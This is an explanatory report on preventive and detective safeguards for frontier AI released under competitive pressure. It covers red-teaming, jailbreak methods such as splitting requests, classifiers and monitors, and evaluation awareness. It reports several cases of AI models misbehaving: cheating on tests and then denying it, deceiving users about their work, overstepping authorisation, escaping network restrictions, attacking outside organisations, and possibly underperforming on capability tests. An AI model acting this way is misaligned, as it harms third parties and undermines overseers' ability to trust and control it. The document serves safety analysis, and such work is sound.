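# Preventive and Detective Safeguards for AI Systems Released Under Competitive Pressure

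## Preventive, detective and corrective safeguards

Safeguards on an AI system are measures that prevent or limit the harm it does. A chatbot may give a user working instructions for a poison. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, may delete the wrong files or pay the wrong supplier. Companies that build these systems filter the data that goes into them, test them, monitor them in use and sometimes withdraw them from the market. These safeguards differ in when they act. A *preventive* safeguard acts before harm occurs and makes it impossible or less likely. A *detective* safeguard reveals harm or attempted harm after the event. A *corrective* safeguard limits or repairs harm once somebody knows about it.

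The difference between preventive and detective safeguards matters most for frontier AI, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable of these systems and compete for the same customers. Most preventive safeguards have to be ready on the day of release, so building and testing them delays sales, whereas detective safeguards can be added later. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to rely on detection. Whether that is good enough depends largely on whether anyone can still repair the harm once it is detected.

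### From auditing to computer security

The vocabulary of preventive and detective safeguards comes from accounting, where "internal control" means the checks that an organisation runs on itself so that its money goes where it should and its books are right. An early statement of the distinction appears in *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973), a manual from the accounting firm Touche Ross, whose clients had moved their books onto computers. In the manual, preventive controls keep errors and unauthorised transactions from occurring, while detective controls find the errors that got through, trace their causes and help staff to correct them. The firm wanted both because keeping every error out of a system was not feasible. It also advised its auditors to look for controls early in the processing, where they limit both the damage to files and the correcting that staff must do later, and warned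 that corrections go wrong more often than original entries.

For example, suppose a company requires a second manager's signature on every bank transfer above $10,000. A clerk who invents a supplier cannot send it $40,000 without fooling or recruiting that manager, so the signature is a preventive control. Now suppose the company has no such rule, but an accountant compares the bank's statement with the company's orders at the end of each month, which accountants call a reconciliation. This is a detective control, because it will reveal a $40,000 transfer that matches no order, up to a month after the money left. Asking the bank to recall the transfer and taking the clerk to court are corrective measures.

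Auditors have not agreed on whether correction is a separate kind of control. Touche Ross classed it as part of detection. So does the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), a detective control both discovers an unintended event and corrects it in time. An accounting textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong has three kinds, with corrective controls to fix the problems that detective ones find. The three-way split is more useful for AI, because a developer can learn of a harm and have no means of repairing it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies repair separately: an agent that has caused harm must plan a series of actions that leads back to a safe state, "wherever possible". To isolate that problem, the paper assumes a detector that always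 identifies correctly whether harm has occurred. Developers have no such detector in practice, and correction can start only after someone or something has noticed the harm.

Computer security adopted the same scheme. System Development Corporation (1980), an American software company, reported that auditors and computer security specialists all agreed that organisations should treat their control problems as a whole. It found that innocent errors and omissions caused the largest losses, but that the same basic controls also guarded against fraud. Likewise, a review of an AI system's logs can reveal both a user who is building a weapon and an agent that misread its instructions. ISO/IEC 27002, the current international catalogue of security controls, defines a control broadly as any measure that maintains or modifies risk. ISO (2022) notes that the 2022 edition added attributes by which users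 can sort the controls, including their type. According to *What are the Attributes in ISO 27002?* (2022) by Schellman, a firm that certifies companies against ISO standards, preventive controls act before a threat occurs, detective controls when it occurs and corrective controls after it.

The security version therefore places detection during the event, while auditors place it afterwards. Each suits its setting. An intruder in a computer network may need days to find anything worth stealing, so an alarm during that time is very useful, whereas a false entry in a ledger is complete as soon as the clerk makes it.

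### The point of no return

GAO names timing as the main difference between preventive and detective controls, but this leaves open which moment the timing is relative to. For anyone concerned with the harm itself, the relevant moment is the point of no return, after which nobody can stop or undo the harmful event.

In the case of the invented supplier, the loss may become final two days after the transfer, when the clerk's accomplice withdraws the cash. Until then the bank can recall the money. An accountant who reconciles the books every evening would catch the transfer in time to prevent the loss, but the same check at the end of the month would only discover it. The evening check detects a false transfer and prevents a theft, so a label like "detective" means little unless it is clear which event it refers to.

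Official guidance has the same ambiguity. In an example of a well-run purchase, the State of New Jersey's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) has staff compare the order, the invoice and the delivery record before they pay, and it labels this comparison detective. The comparison is detective because it catches a wrong invoice that has already arrived, but it is also preventive because it can stop public money from being misspent. GAO lists data matching, the comparison of an applicant's details with other databases, as preventive before a payment and detective after it. It adds that agencies can often use the same activity as either kind, depending on when and how they carry it out.

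Responding to a problem in time is harder than detecting it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides an intervention into four steps (detect, understand, decide and intervene), and the point of no return can pass during any of them. Automatic limits can shorten this sequence by acting on a warning sign before anyone understands it. Once people have acted on a harmful output, or its effects have spread to other systems, stopping the source may prevent further damage but does not undo the earlier harm.

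The same software can be a preventive or a detective safeguard, depending on when it runs. One example is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that locks other people's files for ransom, and the chatbot writes it. If the classifier checks answers before the user sees them, it is preventive. It labels the answer harmful, and the system withholds it and sends a refusal. If the developer instead runs the classifier overnight on the day's logs, it is detective. It still labels the answer harmful, but the user already has the program.

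Even in the second arrangement, the developer may still have time to prevent the harm. The user has to pick a victim and get the program onto the victim's machines, which could take a week, and a developer that finds the exchange within that time can close the account and call the police. A user who gets a faked photograph of a classmate can post it within a minute, which leaves the developer almost no time to act. The effect of a day's delay depends on the type of harm, and developers cannot know in advance which of the two they will face.

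Developers can use preventive and detective safeguards at the same time. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists several actions open to a developer that monitors its system, including logging information, filtering or changing harmful content, flagging unusual activity, and triggering a failsafe or a human override. Filtering is preventive. Logging prevents nothing by itself, but it makes later review possible. A human override is preventive only if the human acts quickly enough, and the update warns that the speed of autonomous systems makes them harder to oversee.

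### Ten safeguards in the order in which they act

The table covers the life of a model, the trained program at the core of a chatbot or agent, from the collection of its training data to its withdrawal. In the table, a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, for instance by asking for a forbidden recipe as dialogue in a play. The third column shows whether each safeguard is preventive, detective or corrective with respect to harm to people outside the company.

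| Safeguard | What happens | Kind | What must already have happened when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous training data | The developer leaves out texts on, say, how to make a pathogen more infectious | Preventive | Only the collecting of the texts; the model does not exist yet |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Preventive | The model exists and may hold the dangerous knowledge |
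| Pre-release tests | Testers look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards | Preventive, if a bad result can hold up the release | The developer has built a model with the flaw, but no customer has it |
| Limited access | Only vetted customers get the model or its riskiest functions | Preventive; borderline if the first customers serve as a trial | The developer has released the model to somebody |
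| Live blocking | A classifier stops a harmful request or answer | Preventive | A user has made the request, perhaps with a jailbreak that fooled the model |
| Live monitoring | Software or staff watch a task as it runs and can interrupt it | Borderline: preventive if the interruption comes before the harmful step, otherwise detective | The system is at work and has taken some steps |
| Log review | Staff or a classifier search the records of past use | Detective | The user has the answer, or the agent has finished the task |
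| User reports | A user or a victim tells the developer | Detective | Somebody has met the harm and recognised it |
| Incident reports | The developer tells a regulator, its rivals or the public what went wrong | Detective; preventive for anyone who learns from the report in time | Somebody has traced the harm to the AI system |
| Model withdrawal | The developer takes the model off the market | Corrective | A harm or a dangerous flaw has come to light, and the developer has decided to act |

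Developers need several of these safeguards at once because each fails some of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every context, and that preventing certain harms may take several layers of them, an approach called defence-in-depth. It also notes that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI systems, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

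Ziosi and colleagues group the same measures by where they apply: the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider ecosystem. This helps engineers, who need to know which team has to build what, but it does not separate measures that act before the harm from those that act after it. Live blocking and log review would both sit at the system level, although only live blocking could stop an AI-written scam before the victim loses money.

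Several rows are borderline. A pre-release test detects a flaw in the model, but it prevents the resulting harm only if somebody is willing to delay the release. Limited access is similar when a developer opens a model to a few hundred customers before everyone else, because harm to those customers serves as a warning that can protect later users.

An account ban is the clearest mixed case, and it is missing from the table because it belongs in no single row. Suppose a log review on Wednesday finds Tuesday's ransom program, and the developer bans the user on Thursday. The ban is corrective because it follows from detection, and it does nothing about the program the user already has. But it also stops the request the user would have made on Friday. GAO allows for both roles when it says that corrective action may address the event itself or the deficiency that led to it. How much the ban prevents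 depends on how easily the user can open another account.

Much of the table does not apply to open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model and run it on their own machines, so the developer has no logs to review, cannot interrupt a task and cannot take back the copies. The developer can rely only on safeguards applied before publication, and even refusal training is weaker, because people who download the model can train it further until it stops refusing. Publication cannot be undone, though any harm may come months later.

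A developer that controls its model can take milder steps than withdrawing it completely. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), which classifies responses to real AI incidents, has one category for disabling or removing particular features and another for pausing or limiting use in certain regions or high-risk settings. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of recorded AI incidents, someone stopped the system in 17.6% of 883 incidents with non-agentic systems, 22.9% of 210 with assistive systems and 31.7% of 120 with systems that act autonomously, or about one in five overall. These figures suggest that companies use the remedy in the last row of the table sparingly. They are a weak guide to physical harm or to agents that resist being switched off, because most of the recorded incidents involve deepfakes, defamation, biased classification and misinformation.

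### What competitive pressure means

A developer releases a model under competitive pressure when several developers have models of similar quality and each loses customers while it waits. Suppose three companies sell coding assistants. The first has a new model ready on 1 March and wants six weeks to test it, but the second releases an equally good model the same day. Many customers can switch by changing a setting, and a good part of them do so during those six weeks. The first company bears that loss alone, while the extra testing largely benefits people with no connection to it, such as the future victims of a scam that the tests would have prevented. If all three companies waited, none would lose customers to the others, but each would still gain by going first.

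This pressure does not affect all the safeguards in the table equally. SUNY New Paltz's staff guide *Preventative and Detective Controls* points out that preventive controls take a major effort at the design stage but little spending afterwards, whereas detective controls are a continuing expense. For a company in a race, the initial effort is the harder part because it comes while rivals are selling. Live blocking fits this pattern less well, since the developer must run a classifier on every request for as long as the model is on sale.

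Government agencies face this problem in emergency relief, when they have to pay people within days of a disaster. GAO warns that the urgency to deliver a service may keep managers from getting preventive controls ready in time. It generally advises managers to consider prevention first because that is usually the most cost-efficient use of resources. When they cannot put a preventive control in place, it advises them to strengthen their detective controls and run them faster. GAO expects such cases to be "rare". Its advice rests on the assumption that an agency can ask for the money back when it finds an overpayment, which is usually true of relief payments.

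## Testing safeguards before release

A developer cannot know that a preventive safeguard works until somebody has tried hard to get past it. This testing happens after the model is finished but before it earns any money, so a company under competitive pressure wants to shorten it.

Safety testing can mean two different measurements. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended server. A safeguard test measures how hard it is for someone to get that ability out of the model once refusals, classifiers and account checks are in place. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is based on capability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. A model that met either condition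 would still be at the Critical level even if it refused every request from a criminal.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was more capable of exploiting software flaws than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it exploited recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Its safeguards were also weaker in the first tests, where it resisted jailbreaks less well. OpenAI left the ability in place and tightened the limits on what the model will help with, acknowledging that this also blocks some legitimate security research.

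Testers usually measure a model's capabilities with its refusals trained out or its classifiers switched off, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. When testers lack skill or time, both capability tests and attacks on the safeguards give falsely reassuring results, because the model looks less capable than it is and the safeguards look stronger than they are.

### Turning attackers' effort into a risk estimate

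The most complete public description of a safeguard test is the worked example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. In the example, a hypothetical developer has a chatbot that could help a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer has trained the model to refuse, checks users' identities, runs classifiers on requests and answers, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the system daily on the jailbreaks it has found. It wants to show that the expected harm from releasing the chatbot, in deaths or dollars a year, is below a threshold T.

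The test starts with specialists in a type of harm listing the requests a novice would need to make to cause it. The developer then hires people, called a red team, to attack the safeguards. They may reword a request, split it into harmless-looking parts, search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets. A grader scores each answer they get on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. Each attacker's results give a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

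Clymer and colleagues describe contractors who get a bonus if their attacks succeed. The contractors hold no shares in the company, because an attacker who would profit from the launch has a reason to fail.

Account bans need a separate test. If the system banned attackers during the main test, they would spend their days opening new accounts and find few jailbreaks. They therefore keep their accounts, and the developer adds a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which sets the penalty. With daily retraining alone, an attacker with a fresh jailbreak could work through the whole list in an afternoon. A real novice has laboratory work or coding to do between questions and benefits from only a few answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore retrains every 24 hours or after every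 three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

The next step turns hours into risk, and Clymer and colleagues call the calculation an uplift model. The expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how long people keep trying before they give up, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer estimates *p(t)* for a world without the chatbot, for the chatbot without safeguards, and for the chatbot with them. The uplift is the third risk minus the first. (The formula printed for the first case uses the curve for the chatbot without safeguards. This must be a slip, since the paper defines a separate curve for a world without the chatbot.)

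The calculation treats safeguards only as a delay. A novice who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r/Q* days to make *r* requests, and evading the safeguards adds *E(r)* days, a figure taken from the red team's curves. A novice with the guarded chatbot therefore reaches the same chance of success as one with the unguarded chatbot, but *E(r)* days later.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year start an attempt, and each has a 5% chance of success if they finish the work and none if they stop early. Without the chatbot, the work takes 200 days and 1% of people finish. With the unguarded chatbot, it takes 30 days and 40% finish. Safeguards add another 30 days, and 15% finish. The expected number of successes a year is then 0.05 without the chatbot, 2 with the unguarded one and 0.75 with the guarded one. The safeguards remove nearly two-thirds of the added risk, but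 the release still adds 0.7 expected successes a year, fourteen times the original level. If each success killed 1,000 people, the developer would have to accept 700 additional expected deaths a year or hold the model back.

The developer in the example follows three rules. It does not release a model whose estimated risk is above T. It keeps red-teaming the model after release, because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks and some will share them. When the estimate rises towards T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

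Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary, but they show how to check such a figure. They simulate all the safeguards failing on one day because somebody has published a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any question. The risk then takes three months to cross T, since novices still have to do the rest of the work, so a developer that reacts within one month is in time. This part of the case depends on detection and correction, which work because the developer has months to act. Clymer and colleagues say a month is too slow where a user could cause the harm in a few days, and they leave such harms to future work.

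They also call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The red team measures one input, and experts have to guess most of the others, including how many people would try and how long they would keep trying. The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, which looks optimistic because news of a working method might well attract people who would otherwise not have started. Still, a developer that fills in the model has to put a number on each guess, which others can then dispute.

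### What takes weeks and what runs overnight

Human attackers are the slow part of testing safeguards. Outside experts need contracts, access and time to learn the system. A bug bounty, in which a company pays anyone who reports a flaw, depends on strangers hearing about it and finding time to take part. A company also can't replace one person working for ten weeks with ten people working for one week, because attackers build on what they learn from the system's refusals. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to have months, most of them after the release.

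Repairs make testing take longer. Suppose an attacker finds a universal jailbreak on day 12, and the developer retrains its classifier by day 14. The results so far are for the old classifier, and the new one may have gaps that the old one did not, so the attackers start again. Three rounds take six weeks, which is all the time that the coding-assistant company in the earlier example wanted before its launch.

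Software can do other parts of the testing in hours. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests, which try every jailbreak from earlier testing periods against the new model, and used automated attackers to search for new ones. It also ran a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. A developer can repeat tests like these on every version, including one finished the night before launch. But regression tests only cover known attacks, and automated attackers may miss attacks that a skilled person would find through patience or unusual ideas.

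When jailbreaks are rare, a red team may find only one or two in the whole test, too few to show how well the daily retraining removes them. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many edited variants of each jailbreak and giving them to different attackers, so that one success yields many trials.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Testers often report a failure rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) instead of a time. A run of tests with no failures sets an upper limit on this rate but doesn't show that it is zero.

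Let the true failure rate be *p*, and suppose the tests are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next. The chance that *n* tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% ceiling is the value of *p* at which this chance has dropped to 5%, because with any higher rate a clean run would be an even less likely piece of luck. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

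p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred clean tests show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests, or about 4.7 million tests if one of them fails. A person who needs five minutes to write a request and judge the answer would take about 125 working years to do three million, so testing on this scale has to be automated. If all of OpenAI's 54,000 simulated tasks had come out clean, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below one in 18,000.

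A failure rate of one in 18,000 would be good enough for some harms, since few people will mind an occasional insult. But a popular chatbot might get a million harmful requests a day, and even a failure rate of one in a million would let one through each day on average.

The rule also requires the tests to be independent and to resemble real use, and attackers break both conditions. Three million paraphrases of the same thousand requests are closer to a thousand tests than to three million. More importantly, attackers read each refusal, change their approach and try again instead of sending random requests, so the chance of failure on the hundredth attempt depends on the first ninety-nine. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, the safeguard's failure rate against them is close to 100%, and it rises for everyone else as soon as they share the jailbreak. A run of random requests with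 no failures gives an upper bound on the harm from careless or casual users but is very weak evidence about the harm a determined attacker could do.

It makes more sense to count attackers than requests. Suppose 60 skilled people work separately for 40 hours each and none finds a universal jailbreak. By the same rule, fewer than 5% of equally skilled people would find one in 40 hours. But if 10,000 such people try after release, as many as 500 could succeed, and only one would need to post the method for others to use it. This is a good reason to measure how long evasion takes, as Clymer and colleagues do, and to keep measuring it after release.

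### Testing detection before there is anything to detect

Developers can test a detective safeguard before release, when there is no real misuse to find, by planting some. Suppose a company intends to run a classifier over each day's logs. It can have people who did not build the classifier write 200 harmful conversations, hide them in logs from an earlier model, and measure how many the classifier finds and how quickly. If it finds all 200, the 3/n rule gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 1.5% on the share it misses, but only for the kinds of harm that were planted.

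The same test reveals false positives, harmless conversations that the classifier flags. If the chatbot has ten million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful, even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 10,000 false alarms, and staff must read about a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one they find. The test shows this only if the planted cases are mixed with ordinary traffic rather than tidy examples.

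Once a case is found, somebody has to act on it, and Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their responses in drills before release. For example, a company could send staff an invented alert at two o'clock on a Sunday morning and time how long it takes until somebody closes the account or restricts the model. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around a restriction meant to keep it off the internet during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Planted cases would have measured the time to the alert, but measuring how long staff took to respond would have required a drill.

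For agents, the developer also has to decide what the detector reads. Asking the agent what it did is easy but unreliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated by breaking a rule or taking a shortcut that the task did not allow. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked directly, models admitted the cheating and described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases. The models' written reasoning was not enough either, since some wrote almost nothing about the step in question. AISI relies on people who read the records together with an AI monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from the institute's pre-release tests that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system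 are weakening.

Tests before launch can't show how many users will attempt a given harm, which harms the testers didn't think to include, or whether staff will still read alerts carefully after six months of false ones. A small release is an easy way to learn how many users will attempt a harm, but it puts the people in that release at risk.

### When the model recognises the test

The calculations so far all assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, puts this assumption in doubt, particularly for alignment tests. These tests involve no attacker and measure whether the model, when given a task, acts as its developer and users intend, for example by staying within its permissions and reporting honestly on its work.

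Current models often show signs of evaluation awareness. GPT-6 Astra showed it in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, in tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research that Forkast reported. OpenAI gave no percentage for GPT-6.2 Astra, but that model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, records more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, according to quotations in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz.

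About a year earlier, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025) reported that the model remarked on being in a test, or refused to go on, about 13% of the time. The difference between 13% and 41.1% does not measure a trend, because the tests and the developers differed. But developers' comparisons between their own successive models also show an increase. Anthropic, for example, reported significantly more spoken awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models.

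Anthropic tried to measure how much Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested affected its results. Its researchers found patterns inside the model that became active when a scenario looked fake, and suppressed them. The model then remarked on being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good results. Anthropic could not rule out that awareness was partly responsible for the low deception rates in its tests.

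OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of "metagaming", meaning a model's reasoning about what a test is meant to check. Models that did this a lot obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in use. So tests may still rank models correctly even when they give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. A correct ranking is enough to show that a new model is no worse than the last one, but showing that the rate of some harmful act is below one in a million requires an accurate estimate of the rate itself.

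A model's recognition that it may be being tested also reduces the number of useful tests. Suppose a model completed three million tests without a failure, but treated 90% of them as possible tests and might have behaved differently otherwise. Only 300,000 would then count, and the ceiling on the failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 100,000. This estimate is pessimistic, but a developer that cannot tell how recognition affected the results has no good grounds for a more optimistic one.

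A model that recognises a capability test might hold back. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this, since its scores on high-level biological tests fell slightly while one outside evaluator found large improvements. He thinks this explanation best fits the mixed results but does not present it as a finding, and an ordinary regression would also explain the lower scores.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they studied a model that attacked real people during an AISI test while it reasoned, on invalid grounds, that they were part of a simulation. In replays of the test, the model often attacked, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

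A model faking good behaviour in tests is a smaller problem for misuse safeguards, because the attacker is a human and the model has little reason to refuse a request in testing and then help with it in use. Clymer and colleagues rely on this reasoning, and also argue that language models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The second argument has held up poorly since 2025.

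### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A release gate is a test or review that a model must pass before it goes on sale. Developers rarely let the public see a gate stop a model, but one case became public in September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed a 28 September *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex.

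Alignment tests stopped the model's release. In the *Journal*'s account, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also overstepped its authorisation by continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

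"For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). According to Mint, the model had improved on "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets hard, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

The public account omits most of what an outsider would need to judge the decision, including the model's scores and the threshold it had to meet. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the *Journal* did not say which two evaluations had got worse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for its users. It is therefore hard to tell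 whether a safety gate overrode a commercial plan or the company declined to ship a flawed product.

The cancellation was also a small setback by industry standards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, so the model already on sale was less than four weeks old. OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for further training. It published a safety report on a sibling, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by mid-November. The gate delayed OpenAI by several weeks while it already had a strong new product on the market, so it has not yet been tested under much pressure.

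GPT-6.2 Astra then passed despite a fault that sounds related. OpenAI reported that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. This fault may have been milder, or the overstepping may have weighed more in September. People outside OpenAI can't tell, because the company hasn't published the standard a model must meet.

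Whether a model passes can depend heavily on the choice of test, as the results for GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.1 Astra was to replace, show. For its launch, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. AISI ran simulations with OpenAI's standard safeguards off and found the reverse order. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated outside software in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have affected the results. Both tests concern staying within scope, so a release gate built on only one of them would have missed the conflicting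 result.

### Tests that cause harm

Testing a model means using it, and capability tests are risky because the testers have often deliberately switched off the preventive safeguards. That leaves only the containment around the test, which is meant to keep the model's actions from affecting the outside world.

Containment failed more than once in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models under test planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later said that more than 1,000 agents were involved. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 evaluation attempts with seven models on simulated company networks and later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber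 test*. In the worst case, which Järviniemi and colleagues investigated, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceived the people who ran it.

AISI ended the running tests and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of a security alert, and it has found no resulting real-world harm. But the alert came after the agent had begun to act on outsiders, and the malicious code stayed out of the project because a developer rejected it. AISI therefore had a working detective safeguard and a gap in its preventive ones.

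Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises AISI for reporting thoroughly within a week, but asks why it was running internet-connected cyber tests without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. AISI has since searched about 40,000 records of past tests and is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future ones. The commentary also describes a simpler failure at Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Irregular accidentally gave Anthropic's models internet access, and on three occasions they began to hack real organisations. It made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models.

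## Blocking harmful requests

Four kinds of preventive safeguard can keep a harmful request to a released model from getting a useful answer: removal of dangerous training data, refusal training, classifiers that read requests and answers, and limits on who gets access. The last two work outside the model and are much quicker to change. A developer can reset a classifier in an afternoon, but removing a subject from the training data means training a new model. Developers short of time therefore rely mostly on classifiers and access limits.

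Anthropic has published a good deal about how its safeguards work together. In June 2026 it released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, has classifiers that block most work on hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted customers, has some of those classifiers switched off.

### Removing dangerous data

A language model learns most of what it knows from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. A developer can leave out a dangerous subject, such as laboratory methods for making a virus spread more easily, by filtering the collection before training. For instance, a keyword list can flag documents for a classifier to check. The filter removes only a small part of the collection, and a model trained on the rest should be worse at that subject however a user words the request, because a jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge the model never acquired.

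A user can restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data by pasting the missing papers into the conversation or letting the model search the web for them. Some dangerous abilities also don't depend on any particular text. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Its strongest models beat specialised protein models without having been explicitly trained for the task. Hacking is harder still to filter out, because finding flaws in software is largely a matter of understanding software, and no company will remove program code from the training data of a coding assistant.

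A data filter also removes knowledge that doctors need. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Such knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning it can help both a drug developer and a poisoner. A data filter removes it for both because it acts before the model has any users whose purposes could be checked.

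### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training starts with a model that may already contain knowledge that could be used for harm. The developer collects harmful requests with suitable refusals, and harmless requests on similar subjects with helpful answers, then adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to respond in the same way. This changes how likely the model is to use the knowledge for a given request, but does not remove it.

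Anthropic measured the result in Mythos 5 with the classifiers off. It sent the model single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and 97.09% of the answers gave no help with the harm. The other 3% or so gave some help, even though the test involved no drawn-out attempt to manipulate the model. The model declined 0.03% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

Safer responses to harmful requests tend to come with more refusals of harmless ones. Without standing instructions, Fable 5 gave harmless answers to 96.94% of harmful requests and refused 0.01% of harmless ones. With a near-final version of the instructions for Anthropic's chat app, the figures were 98.51% and 0.49%. The instructions halved harmful answers and increased needless refusals about fiftyfold, from a very low base.

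Refusal training can fail when a user disguises a harmful request, because the model judges the request from a conversation that the user partly writes. For example, a user can ask for a harmful plan in innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic's reviewers thought Mythos 5 handled this well. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a fake grassroots campaign one at a time, each as a separate technical question, and the model declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones added up to. The model would not see that pattern if a user spread the requests over several accounts.

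### Classifiers that read requests and answers

A classifier is a separate system, so a user who has fooled the model still has to fool the classifier. Anthropic runs two checks for hacking on Fable 5. The first is a small detector called a probe, which runs on all traffic and reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. This adds little computation because the model has to produce those numbers anyway. If the probe detects something suspicious, the conversation goes to a separate language model, which Anthropic has trained on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated red-teamers. The system uses both results to decide whether to block.

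On a benchmark that asks a model to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The delay makes sense because an early step in an attack, such as reading code, looks like ordinary programming, and the purpose becomes clear only after several steps. A classifier that monitors an agent therefore often can't stop a harmful task until the agent has started it.

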